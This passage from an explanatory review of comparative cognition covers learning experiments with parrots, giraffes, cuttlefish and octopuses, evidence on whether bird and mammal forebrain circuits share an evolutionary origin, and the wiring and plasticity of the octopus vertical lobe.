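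This ability, whatever its mechanism, does not seem to require a parrot's brain. *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information* used a similar procedure and found that giraffes needed an average of only 1.2 sessions to reach 17 correct out of 20, compared with 3.9 for the kea. The giraffes chose between two foods instead of tokens, which probably made the task easier to learn. But giraffes have small brains for their size, and the study suggests that the ability may be widespread, which would mean that it either evolves easily or is very old.

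### Cockatoos and a button that stops working

Parrots also use tools, which is good evidence that their learning is general because they lack the habits that biologists have proposed as the origin of tool use. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, parrots do not store food as crows do, and most do not weave nests from sticks. Yet kea have invented ways to use stick tools in experiments, even though their beaks make sticks very awkward to hold. A captive kea that had lost his upper beak began preening himself with a pebble. Some, but not all, Goffin's cockatoos (small parrots from Indonesia) also invent tools. They can bend wire into hooks, which raises separate questions about innate knowledge.

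Some birds with no reputation for cleverness can solve a new puzzle, so solving one is not in itself a sign of unusual intelligence. Clark, Burdass and colleagues (2025), in *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem*, gave emus, rheas and ostriches a wheel that they had to turn until a hole lined up with food. Three emus and a rhea succeeded, turning the wheel in the more efficient direction 90% of the time. One rhea also took the device apart by pulling out the central bolt. None of the ostriches solved it. A stricter test of general learning is whether an animal extracts a rule from many problems and applies it to new ones.

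*Sensitivity to permanent non-functionality in Goffin’s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)* (Osuna-Mascaró, Rovegno and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 15 birds and a touchscreen. Pressing a round button produced a piece of nut, and pressing an arrow skipped to the next screen. Each session used two new coloured backgrounds. At some point the screen flashed when the bird pressed the round button, and from then on the button no longer worked on that background. It still worked on the other background until that one flashed too, and it always worked on a plain white one. The birds saw 100 coloured backgrounds over 50 sessions.

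The birds improved from one session to the next, and they could not have done so by memorising colours, because every session had new backgrounds. They became more likely to skip a background straight after its flash, while continuing to press the button on the background that still worked. So they had learned something like "after a flash, this background no longer works", and could apply it to backgrounds they had never seen.

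The birds applied the rule imperfectly. Averaged over the experiment, they skipped a background on which the button had stopped working about 55% of the time when it first reappeared. On its next appearance, they skipped it only 32% of the time if it was the session's first background to fail, and 50% if it was the second. As more backgrounds failed, the birds also skipped the white screen more often, even though its button always worked. The rule was general enough to transfer, but it was fragile and took many sessions to develop.

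Another recent experiment shows how much learning in Goffin's cockatoos depends on the form of the problem. In an earlier task, the birds learned in about 60 trials to hand over whichever of two balls had the rewarded weight. Primates needed hundreds of trials in comparable tasks, which suggested that flying animals might be especially sensitive to weight. In *Testing weight-based conditional discrimination in Goffin’s cockatoos, Cacatua goffiniana* (Lambert, Rippel-Rachle and Auersperg, 2025), 16 cockatoos received one ball at a time and had to put a heavy ball (23 grams) in a tray of one colour and a light one (3 grams) in a tray of another. None did better than chance in up to 200 trials.

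Chimpanzees did no better over a similar number of trials at the start of their own version of the task. Most eventually learned it, after 390 to 1,562 trials, so the cockatoos may have needed more trials. The birds' earlier success was probably due in part to the procedure, which had made them pick up both balls before choosing. Their difficulty with the sorting task also illustrates that an animal can learn about a property quickly in one arrangement and barely at all in another.

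Individual differences add to the uncertainty. Rössler, O'Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Seizing opportunities*, compared 11 Goffin's cockatoos on 20 puzzle boxes and found that success varied considerably between birds, which fear of new objects did not explain. The result of an experiment on five or six birds can therefore depend heavily on which birds took part. The evidence also has gaps. As of 2022, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, nobody had given parrots a planning test like the one for ravens. The nearest equivalent was an experiment in which six of eight cockatoos held on to a stick while they ate, so that they could use it again.

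### Cuttlefish and octopuses

The best-controlled evidence of self-control in a cephalopod comes from cuttlefish. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues offered six common cuttlefish a choice between two transparent chambers. One held a piece of prawn and opened at once, and the other held a live shrimp, which they preferred, and opened later. If a cuttlefish took the prawn, it lost the shrimp. All six waited for the shrimp, for up to 50 to 130 seconds depending on the individual. In a control test, a symbol marked the shrimp's chamber as one that would not open, and the cuttlefish took the prawn instead of waiting, so they were not just staring at the more attractive food.

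The cuttlefish also learned which of two markers signalled food, then had to switch when the researchers swapped them. Those that learned faster had also waited longer, though a correlation among six animals is weak evidence. Cuttlefish spend much of their time camouflaged and still, so the waiting task may draw on an old habit, like food storing in jays.

Evidence from octopuses is more mixed. A standard test of flexible learning is to swap the correct answer repeatedly. An animal that grasps the pattern should make fewer mistakes with each swap. Octopuses reportedly did this in several older experiments, but some of those experiments gave the animals extra practice with the new answer, some used strong punishment, and in some the experimenter might have given cues. In 2017, Bublitz and colleagues avoided these problems by showing shapes on a monitor to four common octopuses and rewarding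 them with food. One octopus completed four swaps and made fewer errors each time. Another completed one swap, and the other two never learned the first.

In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses can learn by watching one another. Untrained octopuses watched trained ones choose between two balls of different colours. When tested alone, they tended to choose the same colour, whichever it was, and they learned faster than the trained octopuses had. Other researchers disputed the report. It is not obvious why a largely solitary animal that never meets its parents would have this ability. Seeing another octopus seize a ball may also have drawn the observers' attention to that colour without teaching them anything about the result of choosing it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that octopuses are influenced by what others do than that they imitate.

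Octopuses can also learn simple mazes and unscrew jars, but Hoffmann reports that they are rather slow at both and that results vary. One well-known demonstration of an octopus opening a bottle to catch its prey worked only with animals that had opened containers before. Some of the mixed results may reflect a lack of motivation rather than ability. In the wild, some octopuses carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later assemble them into a shelter. This looks like preparation for the future, because the shells give no protection on the way and force the animal to walk awkwardly, but no experiment has shown that these octopuses have a future need in mind. Hermit crabs also carry shelters.

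Octopus learning has at least one clear limit. In 1961, the zoologist Martin Wells found that octopuses could not learn to tell objects apart by weight, although they could by texture. They adjust their grip to a heavy object, so their arms must register the load, but the information apparently does not reach the part of the brain that learns. Cockatoos learned to tell objects apart by weight in about 60 trials. How general an animal's learning can be therefore depends partly on which signals its nervous system makes available for learning.

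### Where the comparison with apes breaks down

Animals from all three groups can learn that an arbitrary signal predicts food, and at least some individuals can change their response when the signal changes. Crows, parrots and cuttlefish can also pass up immediate food for better food later. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* finds that crows and parrots often match primates in cognitive tests. These abilities do not set the three groups apart from other animals. Lind cites evidence that shore crabs and sunfish reject poor prey when better prey is common, and that ordinary learning can produce this behavior.

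The stronger evidence for birds comes from tests with unfamiliar materials, in which ravens saved tokens, kea took account of a barrier, and cockatoos applied a rule to new backgrounds. There is no comparable set of results for octopuses. Researchers have given the primate test battery to apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, parrots and ravens, but there seems to be no version for octopuses. Adapting it would be difficult because many of the tasks depend on a relationship with a person, and the cups and cloths would have to work underwater for an animal that can taste with its arms.

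Schnell and colleagues argue that comparing chimpanzees, corvids and cephalopods could show which pressures favour memory for particular events, planning, causal reasoning and imagination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. But their 2021 review of cephalopod intelligence found that many claims of complex abilities, including planning, causal reasoning and attributing thoughts to others, rested largely on anecdotes.

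Evidence from cuttlefish cannot fill this gap for octopuses, because the two have long lived very different lives. A fairer comparison with apes would start by testing whether octopuses can apply what they learn to new cases. Researchers could, for instance, adapt the matching task used with pigeons. Pigeons transferred that task to new pictures only once the procedure suited them, so a few failures by octopuses would not show that they cannot transfer what they learn.

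## Bird and mammal forebrains compared

Ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans on several kinds of test, although a raven's forebrain looks nothing like a neocortex. Birds may have evolved a different mechanism for the same abilities, or they may have independently evolved the same mechanism as mammals. Both groups may also have inherited the essential wiring from a common ancestor, with only its outward arrangement changing.

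### From input to output

In mammals, signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the neocortex through the thalamus, a relay centre in the middle of the brain. The standard account of what happens next has three steps, each of which depends on a different kind of excitatory neuron (one that makes other neurons more likely to fire).

1. Input: fibres from the thalamus end mainly on neurons in layer 4.
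2. Local processing: layer 4 passes the signals to layers 2 and 3, where neurons combine them with signals from other parts of the cortex.
3. Output: layers 2 and 3 pass the result to layers 5 and 6, which send it out of the cortex to the thalamus, the brainstem and other regions.

Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, regulate every step. The arrangement repeats across the neocortex in narrow columns that run through the layers, and horizontal fibres link the columns. The real wiring is more complicated. For example, some deep-layer neurons connect only to other parts of the forebrain.

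In a bird's DVR, each step has its own cluster or clusters. The thalamus sends visual signals to a cluster called the entopallium. From there they go to parts of the nidopallium and mesopallium, which combine them, and then to the arcopallium, which sends the result out of the pallium. Birds have a second circuit of this kind in the hyperpallium, a region at the top of the forebrain that develops from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex.

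| Step | Mammal neocortex | Bird DVR (vision) | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated part |
| Local processing | Layers 2 and 3 | Nidopallium and mesopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

When Harvey Karten began mapping the pathways in pigeons in the 1960s, neuroanatomists thought that the DVR controlled only reflexes. He based his case for a common origin on the step-by-step match between clusters and layers. The match supports a common origin only if such a circuit is unlikely to evolve twice.

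### Layers and columns in the bird brain

Bird and mammal forebrains turned out to be more alike than Karten could see. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020), Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in brain slices, and injected tracers to follow particular connections. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose describe the results in *Why birds are smart* (2024). Throughout the sensory areas, which make up more than half of the bird pallium, fibres cross at right angles and form layers and columns. The same small circuit repeats from column to column, and it is nearly identical in pigeons and barn owls, which are only distantly related.

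The DVR differs from the neocortex in two important ways. Its input layer receives a great deal of feedback from other layers, while layer 4 in mammals receives only limited feedback. The DVR also has no output layer of its own, so its signals leave through the arcopallium, a cluster of neurons.

The layers and columns are also absent from birds' associative areas, which lie between the sensory and motor systems and contribute most to flexible behaviour. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, suggest why. The retina sends the brain a flat map of the visual scene. If different circuits have to analyse every point on the map for edges, brightness and colour, an efficient design is to stack several sheets and connect them vertically. An area used to hold a rule in mind has no such map to preserve, so clusters may work just as well. Mammals' associative areas do have layers, perhaps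 only because the whole neocortex develops as one sheet.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, examined one link in the pigeon's DVR circuit by injecting a virus that spreads from neuron to neuron in the direction of the signals. They found that the entopallium, which handles simple features such as colour and orientation, sends many connections to a part of the mesopallium involved in recognising objects. Connections in the other direction were sparse, but some neurons in the mesopallium both received signals from the entopallium and sent signals back.

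A strong forward path with weaker feedback would suit a system that builds up from simple features to objects, as vision in mammals does. That pattern is harder to reconcile with the heavy feedback to the input layer that Stacho and colleagues found, unless most of that feedback comes from other areas, such as the nidopallium. Lu and colleagues also recorded how neurons in the two areas responded to small coloured squares. The mesopallial neurons responded to more elongated patches of the visual field, but the recordings covered only 40 neurons from a few birds, and the tracing experiments used three birds per group. Lu and colleagues warn against assuming that the circuit works like a similar one in mammals, because the excitatory neurons have diverged so much.

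### Which cells the circuits are made of

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that looked for the origins of these circuits by examining individual cells. One of them, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint, measured which genes were active in about 92,000 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and compared these cells with cells from mice, lizards and turtles. Cells from different species that use similar sets of genes may belong to a type inherited from a common ancestor.

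Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons had a clear match in the mouse, though their locations sometimes differed. One type, found in a small part of the mouse amygdala (a region involved in emotion), is common throughout the chicken pallium. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus also matched well, but those elsewhere in the pallium had diverged considerably.

For example, the neurons at the DVR's input station most resembled neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex, which processes smells, rather than those in layer 4 of the neocortex, as Karten's account predicts. Unexpectedly, several cell types in the mesopallium resembled neurons from the deepest layers of the neocortex. Some of those deep-layer neurons send signals out to the thalamus, whereas mesopallial neurons mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain. So a bird neuron's job doesn't reliably predict which mammalian cell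 type it resembles, or vice versa.

Zaremba and colleagues also studied about 142,000 cells from chick embryos at eight ages, and found convergence between two regions of the same brain. The nidopallium and the hyperpallium grow from different parts of the embryo, and their neurons are still mostly distinct two days before hatching, but in adult chickens several of their cell types are practically indistinguishable. Earlier experiments that tracked migrating cells found no movement between the two regions, so migration probably does not explain the similarity. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the surge in sensory input after hatching causes neurons with similar functions to develop similar patterns of gene activity. Raising chicks with little visual input could test this.

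### How the circuits develop

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) examines when and where each part of the circuit forms. The researchers injected chick and gecko embryos at different ages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed shortly after an injection kept the chemical as a label, so the researchers could later see which part of the circuit those neurons had joined. They compared the results with the well-known sequence in mice.

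| Circuit | Neurons that form first |
|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Output |
| Chick DVR | Input |
| Chick hyperpallium | No fixed order |
| Gecko DVR | Input |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Output |

The last neurons to form also differ. In mice they join layers 2 and 3 and do local processing. In the part of the chick DVR around the entopallium, they are not part of the sensory circuit. A single mouse stem cell can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit, while the chick DVR circuit requires at least two stem cells in different places.

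Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then compared gene activity in early-forming neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. They pooled equal numbers from the two species and sorted them into groups with similar gene activity. Four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four inhibitory groups did. The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately.

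In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats because they work alike but the embryo builds them in radically different ways. The comparison also fits because both wings came from an inherited forelimb and both circuits came from an inherited pallium, with inhibitory neurons that even lampreys share.

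The conclusion depends on the assumption, which Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state openly, that an inherited circuit should still develop in the same way. Other inherited organs don't always do so. The embryologist Gavin de Beer pointed out that the gut is homologous in all vertebrates, though it forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks and from the floor in lampreys. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that their methods cannot rule out an inherited circuit whose development later changed, but they think it unlikely because they know of no homologous brain circuit that develops so differently in different animals. The cerebellar circuit, for example, forms in the same order in all the amniotes they have studied.

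They also point out that nobody has found a three-step circuit of this kind in the amphibian pallium. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the circuit could have evolved after the amphibian line split off but before the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, and both groups could then have inherited it.

They also simulated networks that grew by adding neurons in either the mouse's order or the chick's, and the two ended up with similar spontaneous activity. But the connections in these networks were random within and between regions, and the networks had no task. The simulation shows that the order of construction may not matter much to overall activity, but it doesn't show that the finished circuits process information in the same way.

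### The DNA that controls the cells

The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), compared mice, humans and chickens by their enhancers. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that helps to switch on a gene in particular types of cell. Control proteins attach to short sequences within it, and the combination of these sequences acts as a kind of code for the cell type. Hecker and colleagues used deep learning to identify these codes and measure their similarity across species. This method can reveal similarities even where the enhancers have changed too much for a letter-by-letter comparison.

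Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells had very similar codes in birds and mammals. According to Zaremba and colleagues, the enhancers also confirm the match between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the neocortex. Some of the genetic instructions for building a pallium therefore probably predate the split between the two groups, though the circuits may not.

### Where the studies disagree

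All three studies support the idea that birds and mammals inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor. The origin of the excitatory neurons is less certain, especially in the hyperpallium, where the doubt is greater than in the DVR. Zaremba and colleagues think that neurons in the hyperpallium's input area are homologous to neurons in layers 4 and 5 of the neocortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues stress that the hyperpallium develops differently from both the neocortex and the DVR. But they also found that the gecko's dorsal cortex, which grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex, forms its output neurons first, as the neocortex does. Mammals and geckos may therefore have kept an old sequence that birds lost. The gecko evidence is thin, with only two or three embryos at each age, but it means that a separate origin is better supported for the DVR circuit than for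 the hyperpallium's.

The studies also differ over intermediate progenitors, cells that divide again before becoming neurons and so increase the number of neurons a brain can make. Zaremba and colleagues found a clear equivalent in chicks and inferred that the common ancestor had them. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent, though they looked mainly at an early stage and accept that such cells may matter more later. Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues searched turtle embryos for the gene activity that usually marks these cells and did not detect it (*Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, 2026). If turtles do lack them, either their line lost them or birds and mammals evolved them separately.

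Jiménez and colleagues also found that the DVR has a similar organisation in turtles and geckos, and they think the common ancestor of all amniotes had the same territory. The circuit inside it could still have evolved separately in each line. Biologists disagree on how many territories the embryonic pallium has. One model divides it into four, another into six, and a third treats the bird pallium as continuous. Arguments that two circuits cannot be homologous because they come from different territories depend on which model is right.

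Quanta Magazine reported that specialists interpreted the same results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, thought the results proved Karten's opponent Luis Puelles right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought they fitted Karten's ideas better. The disagreement is partly about terms, because Rueda-Alaña and colleagues call two cells convergent if they have the same gene activity but different embryonic origins, while some other biologists would call them homologous.

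### Four features that may be hard to replace

Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose propose four features that clever birds and clever mammals share but probably evolved separately. They reason that a feature would not evolve repeatedly if it were easy to do without.

The most straightforward similarity is a large number of associative neurons in the pallium. Crows have about twice as many as ostriches, although an ostrich's brain is 2.5 times as large. Dense packing helps birds fit so many neurons into a small head.

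They also propose that birds have a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, the part of the mammalian brain most involved in planning and holding rules in mind. This region, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), is a cluster at the back of the DVR. It connects the sensory areas with the areas that prepare movements, and its neurons can represent abstract rules. Güntürkün and colleagues think it cannot be homologous to the prefrontal cortex because it belongs to the DVR. Crocodiles have a tiny NCL, so the region is probably older than birds. Crows and parrots would then have inherited it from a common ancestor and would count as one case of its evolution rather than two.

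The third feature is a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas, where it helps select relevant information and signals success. Birds and mammals probably inherited the dopamine system itself from a common ancestor, but if Güntürkün and colleagues are right, the dense supply to a region used for planning and decision-making evolved separately.

The last concerns working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds for use. When a monkey has to remember a picture, neurons in its prefrontal cortex stay active after the picture disappears. This activity looks continuous when researchers average many trials, but in a single trial the electrical activity of groups of neurons rises in short bursts. Fast bursts occur when new information is stored, and slower bursts suppress the fast ones. Güntürkün and colleagues report strong evidence of the same pattern in the NCL of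 crows, even though the NCL has no layers.

Other parts of the mammalian brain seem easier to replace. In mammals, the hippocampus and the cortex interact during sleep to make memories last. Güntürkün and colleagues report that birds lack the direct connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal-like area, and several of the brain rhythms involved. Yet food-storing birds have some of the best memories of any animal. Birds therefore seem to store and retrieve memories in another way, though nobody knows what it is.

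Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative. Pigeons also have an NCL with a rich dopamine supply and neurons that stay active during working-memory tasks, but they take much longer than crows to learn comparable tasks and are worse at applying what they learn to new material. These shared features may be necessary for complex cognition, but they do not explain why crows are better at it than pigeons. The number of associative neurons could explain more of that difference.

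To show that a feature is hard to replace, researchers would also need to find that animals without it never reach the same abilities. A list drawn from two successful groups cannot show this. Güntürkün and colleagues recommend comparing the brain networks of clever and less clever species within the same class, since many species have similar large-scale networks regardless of their abilities.

### Neurons that respond to number

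The most detailed evidence that the NCL and the prefrontal cortex work alike comes from recordings of single neurons. Andreas Nieder and his colleagues trained crows to judge whether two displays contained the same number of items. Some NCL neurons fired most for one number, such as three, and progressively less for numbers further from it. Others responded most to an empty display, as if zero were also a quantity. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond to number in much the same way.

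This pattern helps to explain why animals confuse close numbers, such as four and five, more often than distant ones, such as two and five. A neuron that prefers four may also respond fairly strongly to five. Güntürkün and colleagues note that pigeons and monkeys both make this kind of error, and that both find a given difference harder to detect as the numbers get larger.

In an experiment that Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe, Nieder's team also trained crows to report whether they had seen a faint stimulus. At a certain brightness, the birds detected it only about half of the time. Some NCL neurons fired according to the bird's report rather than what was on the screen, even when the crow reported a stimulus that was not there. A separate group of neurons signalled that the crow had seen nothing. The birds had learned to report absence as well as presence, so the activity of this second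 group may reflect training rather than a category that crows have naturally.

The number neurons show that a cluster of neurons can represent information in much the same form as a layered cortex, but not that the two compute it in the same way. Any animal that learns to tell three from four needs some neurons that respond differently to the two numbers, and many circuits could produce that difference. Güntürkün and colleagues say that the network structure of the NCL is still unknown. Until researchers map it, the known similarities between the NCL and the prefrontal cortex are mainly in their activity and their connections to other regions, and much less in their internal wiring.

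### Do the parts matter, or the design?

These findings can be read as support for the view that general learning is easy to evolve. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Zaremba told Quanta Magazine. Birds build theirs with neurons that resemble a mammal's smell-processing cells, in a different part of the embryo and in a different order. They also do associative work without needing layers. If so many details can change without much loss of ability, evolution did not have to find one exact combination of parts.

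But the findings also suggest that few overall designs work. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues argue that "functionality limits diversity", meaning that circuits that do the same job under the same physical limits have to end up similar. Tosches also thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent brain, at least in vertebrates. If ten designs worked equally well and were equally easy to reach, two lineages would evolve the same one only 10% of the time, and with a hundred designs, only 1% of the time. A match is therefore some evidence that the number of such designs is small.

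The calculation assumes that the lineages evolved their circuits independently, but birds and mammals did not, because both started with a pallium, a thalamus that sends signals to it and the same set of inhibitory neurons. This shared starting point may have led them to similar circuits even if many other designs would have worked. The match is also less surprising when it is described loosely, since almost any system that uses information has an input, some processing and an output. Repeated columns with fibres at right angles are a more specific similarity, and so better evidence of a constraint, but birds have them only in their sensory areas.

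The two readings are compatible, since one is about parts and the other about their arrangement. If only a few designs work, they were not necessarily hard to find. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on development, compares the circuits to pyramids, which people built independently in Egypt and South America because other tall structures fell down. Builders did not need a long search to find that shape, because even a heap of stones is a rough pyramid. Brain circuits may have been just as easy to find if crude versions were already useful, but the finished circuits do not show whether they were. Similar learning circuits in octopuses and vertebrates would be stronger evidence that few designs work, because octopuses have neither a pallium nor a thalamus.

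## How the octopus brain learns

An octopus has around 500 million neurons and a bee has about a million, according to the 2025 review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022) reports about 200 million cells in the octopus's central nervous system, so roughly three-fifths of the neurons are in the arms and the rest of the body. About two-thirds of the central neurons are in the two optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes.

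Circuits in the arms control much of the reaching and gripping, but the brain controls skin colour more directly. Hoffmann describes neurons that run from the brain to the skin, where they control the muscles around millions of tiny pigment sacs.

The vertical lobe has about 25 million neurons, roughly half the total in the central brain outside the optic lobes. The human hippocampus has about 40 million.

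### From input fibres to output cells

The vertical lobe receives its main signals from the superior frontal lobe, which passes on largely visual information that other regions have already processed. The signals spread from 1.8 million input fibres to more than 22 million small cells, then converge on a much smaller number of large output cells. J. Z. Young and E. G. Gray worked out this basic plan with microscopes in the 1960s and 1970s, but they could not follow individual fibres from cell to cell.

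In *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) made a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, for a small block of tissue from the vertical lobe. They cut the block into 892 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced 516 cells and fibres through the images. They found two kinds of small cell where Young and Gray had seen one.

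| | Estimated number | Main connections |
|---|---|---|
| Input fibres | 1.8 million | Each reaches about 12 simple cells, as well as some complex cells |
| Simple cells | 22.3 million | Each receives one input fibre and excites output cells |
| Complex cells | 400,000 | Each receives dozens to hundreds of inputs and probably inhibits output cells |
| Output cells | 65,000 | They carry the lobe's signals to other parts of the brain |

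The single input to each simple cell was surprising because the corresponding cells in other learning circuits combine several. All 50 input sites that the team examined on these cells received just one fibre, and 25 of the 28 simple cells it traced in most detail appeared to have no other input.

The complex cells seem to measure the general level of activity and subtract it from what the output cells receive. This could help an octopus recognise the same object in bright and dim light. The evidence that the complex cells inhibit the output cells is indirect, coming from chemical staining and earlier electrical recordings of the output cells. On one short stretch of an output cell, the team counted connections from 160 simple cells and only six complex ones.

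Signals in the block travelled almost entirely forward, from the input fibres through the small cells to the output cells. The block was only about 1/13,000 of one animal's vertical lobe, so the map could be missing a rare type of connection. But electrical recordings show similar properties in all five ridges of the lobe, which suggests that the basic wiring is the same throughout.

*Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) sorts the complex cells in the same images into five types by shape. The types receive different mixtures of signals. One gets 79% of its inputs directly from the input fibres, while another gets 63% from simple cells. Two of the types are based on only three or four cells each, so the classification may change. Large output cells made up 0.68% of the sample, which would mean about 170,000 in the whole lobe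 instead of the 65,000 Young estimated. Some other cells look like immature neurons, so adult octopuses may keep adding neurons to the lobe, perhaps only because the animals grow so fast.

### Why spreading signals out makes learning easier

Suppose an output cell should respond to a dangerous object but does not fire. If only one layer of connections can change, strengthening the connections that were active at the time corrects the error. If two layers can change, the right change to a connection in the first layer depends on the signal's effect in the second. AI engineers solve this problem with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Byrnes notes that neurons cannot carry out backpropagation in its standard form, and that researchers disagree about whether neurons do something equivalent.

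Pattern separation avoids this problem. Fixed connections mix the inputs in a wide middle layer, so only the connections leading out of that layer need to change.

For example, suppose an animal detects four features, numbered 1 to 4. Object A has features 1, 2 and 3, and object B has features 2, 3 and 4. All connections to an "avoid" cell start with zero strength, and when the animal gets a shock from A, each active connection gains one unit. The middle layer could contain one cell for each pair of features or one for each group of three, with each cell firing only if all its features are present.

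| Middle layer | Active cells shared by A and B | Response to A after the shock | Response to B after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A cell for each pair | 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A cell for each group of three | 0 of 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without a middle layer, the animal becomes almost as wary of B as of A. If it then learns that B is safe, it loses much of its fear of A. With cells for groups of three, what it learns about one object has no effect on the other.

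This separation requires a lot of cells. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and real senses provide far more than 100 features. A brain can manage with a random sample of the combinations, as long as the sample is large enough to include some useful ones.

Some problems require such combinations. Suppose that red balls and white cubes give a shock, while red cubes and white balls are safe. An output cell that only adds up separate signals for red, white, ball and cube cannot learn this. The two dangerous objects together contain each feature once, and so do the two safe ones, so the two pairs always have equal total scores. No set of connection strengths can therefore put both dangerous objects above a threshold and both safe ones below it. A middle layer with one cell for "red ball" and another for "white cube" makes the problem easy.

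The octopus's simple cells cannot provide this kind of middle layer because each receives one signal and passes it on roughly in proportion to its strength. Twelve copies of a signal contain no more information than one, but they may still be useful. Each copy has its own adjustable connection, so if the copies go to different output cells, the same feature can strongly affect one output and barely affect another.

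Bidel and colleagues suggest that the combining happens one stage later. Several hundred simple cells and a few complex ones run together in a bundle and connect to the same part of an output cell. The bundle could then combine features as a single cell does in other animals. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has recorded how a bundle responds to different objects. If the output cell only adds up the bundle's signals, it could not solve the problem of the balls and cubes either, and a later stage would have to. The superior frontal lobe might also combine features before they reach the vertical lobe.

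### Where the connections change

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after a burst of heavy use. Neuroscientists have studied it mostly in the mammalian hippocampus, where it is a leading candidate for the cellular basis of memory. In 2003, Hochner, Brown and colleagues reported in *A Learning and Memory Area in the Octopus Brain* that slices of the vertical lobe show a similar effect, which they interpreted as convergent evolution.

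In the best-known mammalian form of LTP, a molecule called the NMDA receptor detects when the sending and receiving neurons are active together. LTP in the vertical lobe does not need this receptor. It occurs where the input fibres meet the simple cells, and depends on nitric oxide, a gas that the simple cell probably produces when it is strongly active. The gas spreads back to the input fibre, which then releases more of its chemical signal. Bidel and colleagues found that the simple cell partly wraps around the end of the connection, which would help confine the gas to the right fibre. Serotonin also reinforces the change, much as it strengthens connections in the sea slug *Aplysia*, so part of the mechanism may come from a shared mollusc ancestor.

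Cuttlefish have the same basic circuit but change a different set of connections. In *Alternative Sites of Synaptic Plasticity*, Shomrat, Graindorge and colleagues (2011) found LTP between the small cells and the output cells in cuttlefish, instead of between the input fibres and the small cells. They argue that both circuits can perform the same computation. If an input of strength *x* passes through a connection of strength *a* and then one of strength *b*, the output cell receives *a* × *b* × *x*, so doubling *a* has the same effect as doubling *b*.

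This works only because the small cells respond in proportion to their input. The two arrangements also differ if a small cell feeds several output cells, because a change in *a* affects all of them at once. Even so, the octopus and cuttlefish lineages separated nearly 300 million years ago, and at least one has since changed where learning takes place without losing the ability to learn.

### What happens when the lobe cannot do its work

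To test what the vertical lobe contributes to behaviour, Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008), in *The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*, cut many of the lobe's input fibres in 12 living octopuses. In 14 others, they stimulated the lobe electrically under anaesthetic to strengthen many of its connections at once. This left less room for further long-term potentiation (LTP), which was 56% weaker in brains they tested afterwards. Control animals had similar operations without the cut or the stimulation.

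All the octopuses had already learned to attack a white ball for food. They now received an electric shock whenever they touched a red ball, and training ended once they had left it alone four times in a row. Those with cut fibres needed about ten trials, twice as many as their controls. The stimulated octopuses seemed to learn slightly faster than their controls. They first left the ball alone after an average of 3.5 trials instead of 4.9, but the number of trials they needed to finish training was not significantly different statistically.

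The next day, both treated groups remembered the lesson poorly. Ten of the 14 stimulated octopuses touched the red ball in each of the first three tests, compared with 4 of the 15 controls. Nearly all the animals still attacked the white ball, so the treatments had not erased older memories or made the octopuses generally passive.

The lobe therefore speeds up learning over a few minutes but is not essential for it. Lasting memory depends on the lobe much more. Shomrat and colleagues think that its output inhibits attacks, which would explain why strengthening its connections helped octopuses avoid the ball sooner. The same treatment used up some of the lobe's capacity for further change, which impaired memory the next day. Lasting memories are probably stored elsewhere, possibly in the optic lobes.

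### The same plan in flies and mammals

Circuits with a wide middle layer are common in animal brains. In a fruit fly's mushroom body, about 50 channels carry smell information to some 2,000 small neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which combines about six inputs. A few output neurons then receive the Kenyon cells' signals. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and the hippocampus both have layers of small granule cells. Byrnes also includes many areas of the neocortex, where layer 4 may play a similar part.

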